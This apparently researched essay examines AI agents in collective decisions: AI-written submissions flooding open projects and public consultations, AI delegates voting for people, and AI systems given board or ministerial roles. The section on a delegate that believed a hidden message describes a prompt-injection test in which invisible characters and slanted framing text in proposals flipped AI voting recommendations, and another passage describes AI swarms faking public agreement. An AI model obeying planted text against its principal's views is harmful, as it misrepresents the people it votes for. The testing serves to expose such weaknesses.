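Asking people to disclose AI use has also had mixed results. A contributor reported that asking had helped the website Stacker News, because reviewers knew what to expect and could take undisclosed use into account later. But it was unclear what counted as use, and he eventually found the question annoying to answer. Disclosure also depends on the honesty of the people who most need checking.

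Automated tests don't separate good contributions from bad ones. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, considered stricter treatment of pull requests that failed the automatic checks on OpenStreetMap's website code, but found from the data that most AI submissions passed. Code can pass its tests and still be unnecessary or hard to maintain, so people have to judge it. Norman was commenting in a discussion, and OpenStreetMap had not adopted his view as a rule.

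Some projects restrict who may submit work. In the Bitcoin Core debate, kanzure said that Ghostty, a terminal program, lets only existing contributors open issues, the reports that ask developers to fix or change something. A tool called vouch leaves more room for newcomers. As willcl-ark describes it, newcomers first ask for permission to submit something in a separate discussion. If no contributor vouches for them, a program automatically closes their submission. willcl-ark considered the tool unnecessary for Bitcoin Core at the time, but noted that AI submissions were increasing.

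Vouching restores a limit on who can take part, somewhat as the communities Ostrom studied limited who could use their pastures. Dishonest members can abuse it, as Douceur warned, but they do less damage than they would in an election because vouching gets a newcomer a review, not a vote. It may still discourage capable people who know nobody in the project, and every project needs some of them to replace members who leave.

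### When anyone may comment

Officials running a public consultation can't require strangers to find a sponsor, because the consultation is meant to be open to anyone the decision might affect. In principle, officials weigh the points people make and don't count comments as votes. Campaigners still try to send as many comments as possible, because a large number looks like public support.

Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk long before current AI systems. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on repealing rules that required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, accounted for about 8.5 million, many in the names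 of real people who had not agreed to them. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names.

Mass comment campaigns often reuse the same sentences, which helps investigators find them. Language models remove that clue. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on changes to Idaho's Medicaid health programme. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments on the changes. When he later asked people to tell his comments from genuine ones, they did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency about the comments so that it could disregard them.

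In a more recent case from an actual campaign, an air-quality regulator in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments against a plan to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board rejected the plan in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had used CiviClick, an AI-powered campaign platform. When the agency contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to it. These denials confirm that some comments were false, but not how many, or whether they changed the board's decision.

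Contacting a random sample of senders would give a better estimate, much as Shahaf and colleagues proposed for false voters. It would test whether people endorse their comments, whoever wrote them. Someone who asked an AI system to draft a letter and then approved it would confirm that it was hers, as would someone who had signed a charity's form letter.

Agents can also shape opinion before a consultation begins. A 2026 article in *Science* warned of malicious AI swarms, coordinated groups of agents that can simulate public agreement. *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) summarises the article's concern that swarms could manipulate online debate at scale and erode trust in institutions. If 200 accounts with different histories and styles all come to share a view, a reader may mistake them for 200 independent people and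 adjust her own opinion. Her comment to the regulator would then be genuine, so no check on its author would reveal the manipulation.

Almeida and colleagues are wary of the usual answer, which is to build more automated systems to register and supervise agents. They argue that this leaves less and less room for human judgement. They want people to lead the audits and to define and record each agent's objectives, so that responsibility can still be traced to a person. Such records would help with agents that a company operates openly, but the organisers of a covert swarm are unlikely to keep any.

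An agency could require a personhood credential with each comment, but this would exclude people who lack one and might deter those who fear being identified. The agency can avoid part of the problem by considering each argument once, however many people submit it. If a comment shows that a cost estimate is wrong, officials can check the figures without knowing who sent it, and 10,000 copies add nothing. If officials also want to know how many people hold a view, they can survey a random sample, which a campaign cannot flood. But as in the IETF's discussions, a swarm of agents with thousands of distinct, plausible objections could still exhaust the people who have to answer them.

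## What happens when agents vote on people's behalf?

Agents can use up the time of people who have to check and answer what they write, but they could also save time for people who have more votes to cast than they can study. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, political scientist Andy Hall gives the example of California's November 2024 ballot. Voters had to decide ten statewide propositions, with a 128-page official guide, before they reached the judges, school boards and water districts further down. Hall says most voters he knows research the top of the ballot carefully, then guess or leave blanks.

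Many small investors own shares through a fund, whose manager votes for them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy for their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible did so.

*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that would read each bill and vote according to its owner's opinions. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their delegates and take back any decision they cared about. Lavi hopes this would make direct democracy workable in large societies, where nobody has time to vote on every law in person.

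AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from a book by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a delegate that votes without asking when its owner's past behaviour makes her position clear, and asks her when it doesn't. In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin proposed a similar agent that votes from inferred preferences and asks when it is unsure. In the last stage of the DAO design in *QOC DAO* (2025), agents built from stakeholders' profiles evaluate each proposal, and their combined result becomes the decision without any human check.

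An agent can make far fewer mistakes if it asks the person it represents when it is unsure. Suppose a member has 50 questions to decide, and her agent is 95 per cent sure of her view on 40 of them and 60 per cent sure on the other ten. If it votes on all 50 without asking her, it will get about six wrong, including four of the ten doubtful ones. If it asks her about those ten, it will get about two wrong, and she has to consider only ten questions. This assumes that she answers and that the agent's confidence is accurate. If the agent were right only 80 per cent of the time when it was 95 per cent sure, it would get eight of the 40 wrong without asking her about any of them.

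### From interview to ballot

A delegate first has to find out what its principal thinks. Fulay, Demir and colleagues recommend collecting general background, views on specific policies and answers to open-ended questions, because the reasons behind an opinion help a model predict other opinions. They also want people to update this record from time to time. Spending more time teaching the delegate should help it represent a person better, but it also reduces the time the delegate saves her.

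The interview can influence the opinion it is supposed to record, as it did for the parent whose view of a social media ban depended on which question came first. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an interviewing agent also decides what to include in its notes and how to interpret a vague answer. In the housing co-operative, an agent might ask a member how often she uses the garden, or whether she would like the co-operative to have more money. Either question is reasonable, but they could lead to opposite votes on the sale. If she reads the notes afterwards, she can correct a mistake, but she may not notice that the agent never asked about her children, who play in the garden every day.

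Next, the delegate has to apply these notes to a proposal. Fulay, Demir and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, one general model serves everyone and receives each member's profile along with the proposal. In the second, developers fine-tune the model, which means training a version of it on an individual's past decisions. Fine-tuning can improve accuracy, but a model trained only on someone's environmental votes may do badly on other subjects.

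With either method, the model can estimate the probability that the member supports the proposal. An investment fund would then add up these probabilities, giving more weight to people with more money in the fund:

estimated support = Σ *v*ᵢ × *π*ᵢ

Here, *π*ᵢ is the probability that investor *i* supports the proposal, and *v*ᵢ is that investor's share of the fund's money. In the co-operative, every member would have the same weight, 1/1,000.

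The organisers also have to choose whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. Suppose the delegates of 600 members each put the chance that their member supports selling the garden at 55 per cent, while the other 400 delegates put it at 10 per cent. Rounding gives 600 votes for the sale and 400 against, so the sale passes. Adding the probabilities gives 370 expected supporters, so it fails. If the probabilities are accurate, rounding leads to a sale that most members oppose. A delegate that fills in an ordinary ballot has to round, so it has good reason to ask its principal when the probability is near 50 per cent.

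The delegate then submits the ballot with proof of its authority, such as a signed delegation token. If a Habermolt user later corrects her agent's opinion, the software immediately recalculates the group's position. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this the most important part of the design but found it hard to get people to come back. Its fellows tried emailing each user about the position she was most likely to disagree with. In a binding vote, such an email would have to arrive before the ballot closes, since the co-operative cannot keep reopening the sale of its garden.

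### How often delegates get it wrong

Researchers can test a delegate by comparing its prediction of a person's view with the person's own answer. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had a voice-based agent interview people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. The model GPT-4.1 read each transcript and estimated the person's support for three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. On average, 82 per cent of its estimates matched the positions people had given beforehand.

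This test was fairly easy because the interview covered the same topics as the proposals. A real delegate would often have to vote on something its principal had never mentioned. Newer models may be more accurate, but they cannot recover an opinion the principal has not formed yet.

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), discusses a related experiment, *Generative Social Choice*, in which 84 per cent of participants said the statement a model had assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is weaker evidence that a model could vote for them. As Lazar and Manuali observe, people may approve of a generated statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreements, and a yes-or-no ballot doesn't allow that vagueness.

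An error rate of 18 per cent need not change the result of a vote. Suppose delegates vote on behalf of all 1,000 members on whether to sell the garden, which 600 members want to keep and 400 want to sell. If the errors are random, the delegates will vote to sell for about 108 of the 600 and vote to keep for about 72 of the 400. The members keep the garden by 564 votes to 436. But if all 180 errors are votes to sell, the sale passes by 580 to 420.

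Systematic bias is a realistic worry. Fulay, Demir and colleagues cite research in which models predicted the opinions of majority groups better than those of minority groups, though they add that detailed personal information reduces this bias. If the co-operative's delegates had the same bias, they might mispredict the views of members with flooded cellars more often than those of members on high ground, and so make that minority look smaller than it is.

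### What members leave out

A delegate can also be wrong because its principal has told it too little. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* uses game theory to work out how much two members would reveal if explaining themselves took time and effort. Each agent starts with a general assumption *μ* about what people want. If a member with preference *θ* reveals a share *α* of the relevant information, the agent's estimate of her preference is, on average:

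*λ*(*α*) × *θ* + (1 − *λ*(*α*)) × *μ*

The weight *λ* is 0 if a member reveals nothing and 1 if she reveals everything. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' estimates. Each member tries to minimise a loss made up of the squared distance between the decision and what she wants, and a penalty for revealing information. This penalty rises ever more steeply as she reveals more, so nobody reveals everything.

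Suppose two members are setting the monthly service charge. Both want $80, but their agents assume that people want $50. Each member can save effort by relying on the other's agent to push the charge up. With the simple formulas that the study uses in its simulations, and money counted in steps of $10, each member reveals only two thirds of her information, so the agents settle on $70 instead of $80.

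Now suppose one member wants $80 and the other wants $20. Neither can rely on the other, so each reveals more, about 89 per cent. The agents settle on $50, the amount the members would have reached by averaging their views in person. Under this model, delegates can therefore serve people who disagree better than people who agree.

Delegates can do better than direct participation only if the study counts effort as well as how well the decision suits the two members together. In the first example, each member has a loss of 1 because the charge is $10 too low, plus about 1.1 for the effort of explaining herself to her agent. Sending agents is therefore worthwhile only if attending in person would mean a loss of more than about 2.1 for each member. This makes delegates better suited to long negotiations than to quick decisions. More capable agents make delegation more worthwhile because people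 have to tell them less.

One member of a pair can gain even when the decision is worse for the pair as a whole. If her views are close to the agents' starting assumption, she benefits when the other member's agent represents him poorly, because the result moves towards her views.

The study compares a meeting where both members send agents with one that both attend. It doesn't cover meetings where some members send agents and others attend, which are likely to be more common. It also reduces each person's preference to a single number, which works for a service charge but less well for a choice between a playground and a bicycle store.

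### A delegate that believed a hidden message

Even a delegate that knows its principal well has to read proposals written by people who want it to vote a certain way. To test this at Free Systems, Hall built a personal delegate with Claude Opus 4.5 and gave it his views on how companies should be run. For a difficult test, he picked a proposal in which shareholders asked Microsoft to report how its AI might endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given.

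Hall then inserted a message into the proposal using characters that people cannot see but the model can read. The message falsely described the proposal as a simple request for transparency and claimed that large investors and both leading advisory firms supported it. This time, the delegate recommended voting yes. Hall says that advanced models often recognise such attacks, and he doesn't report how often his succeeded.

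Hall also built an adviser to imitate ISS, a company that tells fund managers how to vote at shareholder meetings. With suitable instructions, the adviser agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals. But small changes to those instructions, such as stressing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to everyone the company affects, noticeably changed the agreement rate. ISS has also published its principles, so it is likely to be easier to imitate than a private person.

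The imitation adviser was harder to sway than a model without ISS's principles, but Hall changed its recommendation with ordinary visible text. The real ISS had opposed a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes, and the adviser at first did the same. It supported the proposal after Hall added a section called an "evaluation framework", which presented the subject as a priority for large investors. Hall concedes that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

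The co-operative could guard against hidden messages by removing invisible characters before any delegate reads a proposal. Slanted wording would be harder to remove, because any description of the garden sale has to stress something. Hall suggests that delegates ignore claims about who supports a proposal and concentrate on what it would do. He also wants them to warn their users when a small change in wording would reverse their recommendation.

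### Why agreement with past votes proves little

*DAO-AI* tested an agent that voted on behalf of organisations instead of individuals. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. For each of 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, it gathered the text, the forum discussion, similar earlier proposals and the progress of the vote. Its instructions were to choose the option that would do most for the organisation's long-term growth.

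The agent's choice matched the final result 92.5 per cent of the time. People who had voted at least five times matched it 76.6 per cent of the time on average. Copying the leading option explains little of the agent's high match rate, since it still matched 91.7 per cent of results when the researchers withheld the discussion and the running totals. *DAO-AI* concludes that the agent could stand in for an average voter.

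But most of these decisions were hardly contested. In the median vote, the winning option had 99 per cent of the voting power behind it. The picture changes when the winner had 60 per cent or less:

| Proposals | Number | How often the agent matched the result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,383 | 92.5% |
| Contested | 156 | 54.2% |
| Contested, for or against | 118 | 58.1% |
| Contested, several options | 38 | 42.1% |

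On contested yes-or-no proposals, where a delegate's choice is most likely to matter, the agent did only a little better than a coin toss.

Even perfect agreement would not prove good judgement, because the organisation may have chosen badly. In a DAO, the result also reflects the wishes of the largest token holders. A person who votes with the minority lowers her agreement score, however good her reasons are. In the co-operative, a delegate that matched the result and voted against the drains every year would score 100 per cent, even if it represented someone with a flooded cellar.

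The researchers also measured success without relying on the vote, by checking whether the price of a DAO's token rose around the time of each decision. For most kinds of proposal, it rose in 46 to 52 per cent of cases for the options the agent backed, and in 46 to 48 per cent for the options the organisations adopted. *DAO-AI* interprets this as a sign that the agent's votes make economic sense. That seems too generous, because chance alone would produce a price rise roughly half of the time, and the two figures are bound to be similar when the agent and the organisations nearly always chose the same option.

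### When 1,000 delegates are worth ten votes

A large vote can correct individual mistakes. Suppose the members have to judge whether an estimate for the drains is honest, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority in a vote of 1,000 members is almost certain to be right, because the errors largely cancel out. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, one of the classic arguments for letting many people decide. Lazar and Manuali doubt that it would hold for delegates, which may think more alike than the people they represent.

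A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the correlation between any two delegates' votes. It is 0 if one delegate's mistake tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. If a single vote has variance *σ*², the average of *n* votes has variance:

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent votes has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that carry as much information as the *n* correlated ones:

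*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between delegates (*r*) | Independent votes that 1,000 delegates are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 delegates are equivalent to about ten independent voters. Their majority would judge the estimate correctly only about three quarters of the time. Adding more delegates hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is ten in this case.

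A test of a few delegates would probably not reveal a correlation this small. If each delegate is wrong 18 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, two delegates will both be wrong about the same question 3.2 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.1, this rises to only 4.7 per cent.

The formula applies most directly to questions with a right answer. If 600 members vote alike because they all love the garden, their agreement is not an error, and the vote should reflect it. The harm in that case comes from mistakes that many delegates share, such as a tendency to treat any sale at a good price as sensible. People's mistakes are correlated too, since neighbours talk and read the same newspapers. Delegates make the group's judgement worse only if they share more mistakes than the members do.

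There are reasons to expect that they will. One is the opening phrase that many of Habermolt's agents shared. Lazar and Manuali also cite research suggesting that language models' summaries capture the most frequent points in a set of texts but tend to miss rare and important ones. A delegate with this tendency would shift unusual members' positions towards the common view. Both findings suggest similarity, but neither gives a value for *r*. *DAO-AI* doesn't provide one either, because it relied on a single main set-up with one model.

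The co-operative could estimate the correlation by asking a random sample of members to vote in person on several questions before seeing their delegates' choices, then checking how often pairs of delegates had made the same mistake. Using models from several companies would help if the models made different mistakes, but less so if similar training texts had given them the same tendencies.

### Who controls a popular delegate?

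Shared errors are more dangerous when somebody can cause them on purpose. To overturn the garden vote, the building firm needed 201 invented members or the credentials of 101 real ones. If 300 of the members who want to keep the garden let the same model vote for them, the firm would instead need to word its offer so that 101 of those 300 delegates switch sides. It could test drafts on the model in private as often as it liked, without approaching a neighbour who might report it.

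Hall expects something similar in shareholder voting. ISS and its rival Glass Lewis have more than 90 per cent of the market for voting advice, and research he cites suggests an ISS recommendation might move the vote by 20 percentage points. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, to vote on $7 trillion of its clients' assets. Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80 per cent of such votes. Campaigners would then study three models instead of persuading millions of shareholders. He also imagines that people drafting ballot measures could test their wording on the leading models, much as website owners write for search engines.

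The operator can influence the vote even more simply by writing the agents' instructions. *QOC DAO* calls agents' decisions "unbiased", but Hall's results cast doubt on that. Changing a few words of his adviser's instructions shifted its agreement with ISS, so whoever writes those words for a popular delegate can affect many votes at once. An operator can do this without meaning to. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that if people never correct their delegates, the delegates will come to reflect the company that built the underlying model.

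Hall recommends that companies offer models with a range of political outlooks instead of one supposedly neutral model. Lavi puts some hope in open-source AI, which people can run without depending on a large company. This would prevent an operator from secretly changing everyone's instructions, but if everyone downloaded the same model, they would still share its mistakes, and the firm could download it too and practise on it.

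Lavi's main worry is political. Somebody powerful would have to organise a system of delegates for a whole country and then hand power to it, and people who seek power seldom want to give it up. Lavi has no solution to this and argues only that a system nobody has developed won't be adopted. The problem is smaller for a co-operative, whose members could vote to try delegates for a year.

### Should language models stay out of formal decisions?

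Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should not be used in formal decisions, including as delegates, however accurate they become. They accept that an agent might follow its principal's preferences more faithfully than a politician does, and they consider the experiment worth running.

A vote has to settle disputes between people who will go on disagreeing. The losers need a reason to accept the result, and a majority vote gives them one because anyone can understand the rule and check the count. Lazar and Manuali argue that a language model cannot give them such a reason. If a model writes a compromise on the group's behalf, nobody can show exactly how it derived the text from the members' views, and running it again might produce a different text.

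This objection is strongest against systems in which a model makes or drafts the decision. If delegates only fill in ballots, the co-operative can count the ballots as openly as before. A defeated member might still ask why so many delegates voted for the sale. People don't have to explain their ballots either, but they know how they voted. The co-operative could narrow this gap by letting each member check her delegate's ballot before the count, though members who delegate because they are short of time may be the least likely to check.

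Lazar and Manuali also object that delegates treat people's preferences as fixed. People change their minds when they have to face someone who disagrees. A member on high ground might vote against the drains for years and then support them after a neighbour shows her his flooded cellar. Her delegate would keep voting no, since it works from what she said before. Regular interviews could keep its notes up to date, but they would not lead her to visit the cellar.

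The Cooperative AI Foundation replies that delegates are meant to represent people who would otherwise have no voice because including them directly costs too much, not to replace people who already take part. This is persuasive for Vanguard's investors, since 98 per cent of those eligible did not choose a voting policy and so had little influence to lose. It is less persuasive for a co-operative, where members who would have come to the meeting may stay at home because they have a delegate.

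Both the Foundation and the book excerpt in AI Frontiers acknowledge that people could lose the habit of debating issues. Schneier and Sanders nevertheless see delegation as an extension of what citizens already do. Most parents care about their children's education but don't read the books schools assign, because they trust an institution to choose them. That comparison supports delegating matters people are happy to leave to others, but it gives less support to delegating the vote itself, which is how people change institutions they no longer trust.

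They also suggest that agents could speak for children, animals or future generations, who have no vote. This wouldn't replace anyone's participation, so nobody would lose the habit of voting, but these groups cannot correct an agent that misrepresents them. Someone else would have to decide, for example, which outcomes an agent representing a forest should support.

Lazar and Manuali would rather use language models to improve public discussion outside the formal vote. Models could help people find reliable information, translate it for those who struggle with the national language, and moderate online arguments. In the co-operative, an agent might explain the drainage estimate to every member and leave the voting to them. The agent could still slant its explanation, but a member who doubts it can ask a neighbour before voting.

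### Accepting a lost vote

In the study that tested GPT-4.1's predictions, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues also examined losers' consent, the losing side's willingness to accept a result as fair. Participants cast their own votes rather than having agents vote for them. But the study used an interview by an agent and a way of showing people others' positions, both of which a system of delegates would probably need.

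The researchers randomly divided 181 people into four groups. One group had the interview, one saw a display of other participants' views, one had both and one had neither. Everyone voted on three proposals about work. The display showed each interviewee's predicted support for a proposal, and participants could listen to recordings of people describing the experiences behind their views. The researchers then showed every participant a result that went against their vote.

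People who saw the display trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and said they understood it better (by 0.77). They were also more willing to go along with it, though this effect was smaller and less certain. Their support for the policies themselves did not change measurably, so the display seems to have made defeat easier to accept without changing people's views of the policies.

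The results were invented and had no consequences, so the findings may not carry over to a real vote in which someone could lose her garden. The comparison also favoured the display, because people without it saw little more than the result. One participant who had neither tool wondered whether the other participants were real. A simple written explanation might have achieved part of the same effect. The researchers also selected which profiles each participant saw to match the invented result, and an organisation that did this in a real vote would be deceiving its members.

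The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues suggest that the interviewees may have felt more invested in the outcome and so resented losing more. If they are right, members who spend 45 minutes explaining their views to a delegate may find it harder to accept defeat than members who never delegated.

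## What formal places have laws and organisations given to agents?

A delegate uses someone else's right to vote, but a few organisations have announced that they have given an AI system a place of its own. These places range from a chance to comment on a document to a seat on a board. The importance of each place depends on who appointed the system, what it may do and who can overrule it, and press coverage is often wrong about these details.

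### A chance to comment and a seat without a vote

Anthropic consults its models without giving them any power to decide. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic says it gathered feedback on it from several Claude models, made some changes and wrote replies to some of the main points. The company also promises to seek Claude's views on major decisions that might affect Claude.

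Anthropic can reject any of this advice, and it chooses which models to ask. It also trains Claude on the constitution, so it concedes that Claude's approval is not strong evidence that the text is right. Criticism may be more informative than approval because it goes against some of the model's training.

In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer's seat for an AI system called Aiden Insight. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial intelligence board observer appointed by International Holding board of directors* describes the position as non-voting. The directors can ignore the system's advice.

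At its first board meeting, on 6 May 2024, Aiden Insight analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends, according to IHC (2024). A second version attended the meeting on the first-quarter 2025 results and made strategic recommendations, according to a company statement reported in Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*. IHC says the system helps the board make better decisions, but the company's own assessment is weak evidence of whether the directors would have decided differently without the advice. If the directors all rely on the same analysis, a bias in it could affect every vote, as it could when co-operative members consult the same adviser.

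### Albania's virtual minister

Diella has a grander title than Aiden Insight, but its work is less clearly defined. It began as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's website. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence" in a government that parliament approved on 18 September 2025. Its task was to work on public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, which has a long history of corruption in Albania. Diella has no ministry, staff or budget of its own.

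Diella does not legally hold a minister's office either. According to DW, President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. Article 2 of his decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Tirana Times also reports that the decree gives Rama this responsibility, but places the provision in Article 3.

Rama has also described a smaller role for Diella than the title of minister suggests. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, relaying El País, quotes him as saying that the government delegates only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

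The decree makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, but ABC Color reports that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

So far there may have been few decisions to answer for. In September 2026, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

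Prosecutors have accused managers at AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director was charged and placed under house arrest. There is no sign that anyone used Diella itself to commit fraud. But the case weakens Diella's claim, made on a screen in parliament, that it has no relatives or friends to favour, because AKSHI's staff do have them and could change how Diella works.

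Diella's legal status also matters when someone complains about Diella. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government because, she says, officials used her face and voice for the avatar without her consent.

On 17 November 2026, Diella presented a new system of central purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). The government explains in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë* (2026) that technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. More than a year after the appointment, Diella therefore had a public role as a presenter but no independent power over contracts.

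### A director at Kazakhstan's national fund

Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that manages Kazakhstan's national companies, has made the strongest claim to have given an agent a formal place. In October 2025, it presented a system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board, with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board.

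An earlier announcement of this kind came from Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm that, according to Fergana, gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014. Samruk-Kazyna is much larger, and readers can check part of the claim about it against its official documents.

Two documents confirm that SKAI has a seat on Samruk-Kazyna's board. *Board of Directors and its Committees*, in the fund's annual report for 2025, lists SKAI as an elected member from 26 September 2025, the day after a presidential aide left the board. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held in the rest of that year. A May 2026 notice from the stock exchange KASE, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), gave the board's size as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

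The fund is less consistent about what kind of member SKAI is. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, includes SKAI among the eight members but not among the four independent directors. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a platform "used in the work of the Board of Directors", which sounds more like a tool than a member. The fund also uses the name for SKAI Assistant, which combines more than 35 agents to help staff with tasks such as finance and procurement, and it is hard to tell how separate this software is from the board member.

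A single vote would rarely decide anything on this board, because each director has one vote and a simple majority of those present is enough. If all eight directors attend a vote on a bond issue and the seven people split 5 to 2, SKAI cannot change the result. If they split 4 to 3, it can either confirm the majority or produce a tie. Kazakh company law allows a charter to give the chairman the deciding vote in a tie, so the prime minister, as chairman, would decide if the fund's charter does this. The fund's attendance figures show that SKAI took part, but not how it voted or whether its vote ever affected a result.

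The government elected SKAI and, as the only shareholder, can remove it at any time. Control over how it votes is less visible. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would write SKAI's instructions and that the public would never learn what they were. IT specialists who spoke to Fergana called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one thought the system could be useful if it had well-structured data.

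There is also a conflict of interest if the fund's own staff maintain SKAI, because the board is supposed to supervise the managers, and the managers' employees could influence one of its members.

It is doubtful that SKAI can lawfully be a director. Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint stock companies allows only individuals to sit on a board and forbids directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. The lawyer Yersain Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that a separate law on the fund leaves this rule in place. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund replied that under its own law the government elects the board. Ospanov answers that this establishes who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. His reading is more convincing, because the fund's would also let the government appoint a company, which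 ordinary Kazakh law does not allow.

Even if the appointment stands, it is unclear how SKAI can cast a valid vote. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. SKAI can't sign a ballot, so someone presumably has to sign for it, and Ospanov warns that a court might treat this as the kind of delegation that Article 54 forbids. He advises investors who do business with the fund to get written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in.

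However, few people could bring such a case. Under Article 58, a shareholder can challenge an unlawful board decision, and so can a director who voted against it or was absent. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so the challenge would probably have to come from a director willing to oppose the prime minister.

### What the law requires of a voter or director

Lawyers distinguish legal personality from capacity, and an agent would need both to hold office. Legal personality is the ability to have rights and duties, such as owning property or being a party to a contract. Capacity is the ability to exercise those rights oneself. A child in the housing co-operative has legal personality and can inherit money, but she lacks the capacity to vote in an election. A company also has legal personality, although it can act only through people.

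A director must also be liable. If the board approves an illegal payment, a court may order the directors to pay damages or ban them from running companies. These penalties have no effect on a system that has no property or career. This objection is weaker for voters, because nobody can sue a citizen for voting for a bad mayor. Election law mostly requires a voter to be a person of a certain age who belongs to the community, and it holds her liable only for offences such as voting twice.

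Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Under a 2022 Idaho law, "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants and animals. AI was probably not the main concern in either state, since campaigners had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes.

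Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). They could not marry, own property, bear liability or hold a leadership position in a business, so a company in Ohio could not copy Samruk-Kazyna's appointment. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly, as any system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*.

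Claggett told News From The States that courts must be able to hold a human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". This is a reasonable worry about an AI director, because if a system could be held liable, its operator might leave it without the money to pay claims.

The bill's declaration about sentience is harder to defend. A legislature can decide who counts as a legal person, because the law creates that status. But whether a system can feel anything is a question of fact that Ohio's legislature can't settle by vote, and the answer affects whether an agent could have a moral claim to be heard.

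None of these laws clearly prevents a person from letting an agent advise her or fill in her ballot, because she would still hold the right to vote.

### AI candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton

Victor Miller was one of two men who tried to put AI systems into elected office in 2024 by standing on their behalf. He ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter, and so only a real person, could stand. Officials let Miller stay on the ballot as himself. OpenAI, whose model VIC used, shut off his access because it did not allow campaigns to use its tools this way. Miller received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3 per cent, and was eliminated.

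In Brighton, England, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for parliament with AI Steve, an AI version of himself that talked to voters and collected their policy ideas. Endacott said he would attend parliament in person and vote as local people instructed him through the system. He came last, with 179 votes.

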